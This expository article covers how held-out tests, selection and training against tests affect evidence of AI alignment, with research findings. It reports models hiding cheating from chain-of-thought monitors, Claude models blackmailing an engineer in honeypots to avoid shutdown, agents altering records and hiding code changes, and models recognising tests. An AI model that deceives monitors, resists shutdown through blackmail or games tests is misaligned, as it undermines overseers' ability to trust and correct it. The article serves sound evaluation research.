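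Increasing a search from 8 to 48 settings improved deployment performance where the validation ranking of settings carried over well to deployment, but not on Hydrophobic Core. There, choosing the smallest network beat choosing by validation loss in 18 replications and lost in two. The best networks were wide, so the advantage did not come from small size. Choosing by size left the learning rate, dropout and weight decay almost to chance, and the resulting values were closer to the best ones than those chosen by validation loss.

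The activity score was more useful when there was no validation set. When the researchers trained on all the available data, adding activity to training loss gave a lower median deployment error than training loss alone in all four conditions. They did not test whether these differences were significant. They also did not study pretrained models, ensembles or classification, and their best networks for the molecular tasks performed much worse than the published records.

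### Using a held-out test for misalignment

Developers of AI models also use held-out tests to look for misalignment, where a model pursues ends or uses means that its developers did not intend. These tests cover a small and often artificial sample of the situations the model will face in use.

Suppose a developer has a long list of training ideas, 10% of which produce an aligned model, and a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. Out of 100 models, 10 are aligned, and nine of those pass. Of the 90 misaligned models, nine pass. A model that passes therefore has a 9/18, or 50%, chance of being aligned.

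If the developer trains models from random ideas until one passes, the probability for that model is 50%. Finding one that passes takes between five and six training runs on average.

The developer could instead add a penalty to the training loss for failing the test. Suppose a misaligned model that fails needs only a small change to its weights to pass while remaining misaligned. Training would probably make that change. All 100 models would then pass but only 10 would be aligned, so passing would no longer be evidence of alignment.

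Both methods favour models that pass, but training does so much more strongly. At every step, training computes how to change each weight to improve the test result. Choosing one of 20 finished models conveys at most 4.3 bits of information about the test, and none about how to change a model so that it passes.

### What repeated selection does

The 50% figure depends on the training ideas succeeding or failing independently. Suppose instead that there is a 10% chance that alignment is easy and every idea works, and a 90% chance that it is hard and none does. If the first model passes, the probability that it is aligned is still 50%. If the first fails and the second passes, the probability that the second is aligned is 10%, because the first failure is evidence that alignment is hard. If the first two fail and the third passes, the probability that the third is aligned is about 1%.

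It also matters whether the test's errors are random (noise) or systematic (mismatch). If they are random, a second test with independent errors raises the probability that a passing model is aligned from 50% after one pass to 90% after two. If nine of the 90 misaligned models always pass because the test cannot detect their kind of misalignment, repeating the test adds nothing.

Most developers build on whatever scored well last time instead of sampling ideas at random. Suppose a developer starts with an aligned model and makes 20 successive changes, each with a 5% chance of making it misaligned. Without a test, the final model has a 64% chance of being misaligned. If the developer discards every model that fails a test that detects 90% of misaligned models, the probability falls to about 10%, assuming that aligned models always pass and that a misaligned model missed once is missed every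 time. Selection removes most of the misalignment, but the test cannot detect what remains. The winner's curse makes this worse if the developer keeps the highest-scoring model instead of any model above a threshold.

### The case for training on some tests

Critics of the advice to keep tests out of training argue that the two can't be fully separated. Ordinary training already rewards many things that correlate with alignment, such as honest answers, and the training text may include examples much like the test. Leaving a test out therefore doesn't make it independent of training.

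Their argument is easiest to follow in terms of odds:

odds of alignment after passing = odds before the test × (share of aligned models that pass / share of misaligned models that pass).

Selection raises the odds that a model is aligned through the last factor, which is 9 in the example and turns odds of 1 to 9 into even odds. Training on the test lowers that factor but may raise the odds before the test. In the example, the test detects 81 misaligned models. If training made 40 of them aligned and taught the other 41 to pass, half of the 100 models would be aligned. This matches selection and takes one training run instead of five or six.

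The disagreement is therefore about how often training against a test fixes the problem rather than only hiding it. Critics expect more real fixes early in training, while the model is too weak to pass the test deceptively. They also point out that a developer who can afford only one large run cannot select among models, and suggest using tests on small runs to identify bad training ideas.

Selection helps little when few ideas work and the test only weakly separates aligned models from misaligned ones. If only 1% of ideas produce an aligned model, and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a passing model has about a 2% chance of being aligned.

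*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* concludes that developers should probably include some of these imperfect measures in training, and maybe many. A chain-of-thought (CoT) monitor is a program that looks for misbehaviour in the reasoning a model writes before it answers. The article adds that it is important to choose well which measures to train on and which to keep for evaluation. Sceptics object that a developer who trains against a monitor usually can't tell whether the model has improved or the monitor has stopped working. A different kind of measure, kept out of training, could help the developer tell.

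### Evidence from AI developers

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a case in which training weakened a monitor. A small training run, not part of any production model, put pressure on the model's written reasoning. It also rewarded the model for solving tasks, which the model could sometimes do by cheating.

Over the run, words associated with cheating became 61% less common in the reasoning, while signs of cheating in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of cheating that the reasoning did not mention, and that someone reading it would have missed, rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this pressure, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, so the pressure probably caused the decline.

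*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared training data that resembled a test with training data that did not. The tests, called honeypots, put Anthropic's Claude models in fictional situations where misbehaviour would serve the model's goal. In one, the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases on average.

Training the model on about 10,000 scenarios similar to the test, in which the assistant behaved well, lowered the rate of misbehaviour only to 15%. When the responses also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much of this data it fell to about 1%. But training on scenarios like the test did not reduce misbehaviour on a broader, held-out automated assessment.

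Another dataset contained conversations in which the assistant advised a user facing an ethical dilemma, unlike the honeypots, where the model itself faces the dilemma. Training on this dataset lowered the honeypot rate about as far as training on the largest set of honeypot-like scenarios, with 1/28 as much text, and gave the best overall result on the broader assessment. In terms of the odds formula, training on near-copies of the test made the test less informative, while the advice data seems to have made the model better aligned.

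Two things weaken this evidence. Kutasov and colleagues compared many datasets on the same honeypots, which made the honeypots a validation set, so the best dataset probably benefited from some luck. They also note that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios like the honeypots, had a blackmail rate near zero but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, though the two models also differ in other ways.

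The blackmail tests also covered only some of the ways a model can misbehave. In later work published by Anthropic, researchers explored a wide range of simulated deployment settings and found agents altering records, hiding a code change, mislabelling a transcript and coaching a person acting on their behalf.

### Predicting misbehaviour in deployment

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured something close to rank transfer for safety tests, namely whether a test run before release could predict which kinds of misbehaviour would become more or less common than with the previous model. The study covered OpenAI models deployed between August 2025 and March 2026.

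The method takes real conversations with the previous model and replaces the last reply with one written by the new model. Automated graders then count how often each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour occurs in the new replies. The comparison was a set of prompts chosen because they had made models misbehave in the past.

In the 13 cases where a rate later changed by at least half, the simulated conversations predicted the direction correctly 12 times and the challenging prompts seven times, which is barely better than guessing. One likely reason is that the challenging prompts were chosen because they had made an old model fail. Those failures were partly bad luck, so a new model can do better on the same prompts without being a better model.

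Overall, the simulated conversations did not beat the simplest forecast, that nothing would change. For GPT-5.4, they were more accurate than that forecast in 11 of 20 categories but less accurate on average, by the measure that Williams and colleagues had fixed in advance. They did better in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least half, and worse in most of those where it changed less.

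The largest forecasting error was for cases where the model used the browser tool as a calculator but behaved as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. More conversations would not have fixed this, because most of the error came from differences between the simulation and the real product. If the two had matched perfectly, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold.

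A mismatch also arises if a model can tell that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether its own conversations came from tests or from real use. It labelled 99% to 100% of conversations from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones.

Outside researchers cannot access private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. With this data, they correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, which is better than chance but far from reliable.

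A simulation can still miss very rare failures because its sample is too small. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million. Mismatch can also hide failures that depend on a new tool or ability, because conversations with the previous model may never trigger them in the new one, however many the developer simulates.
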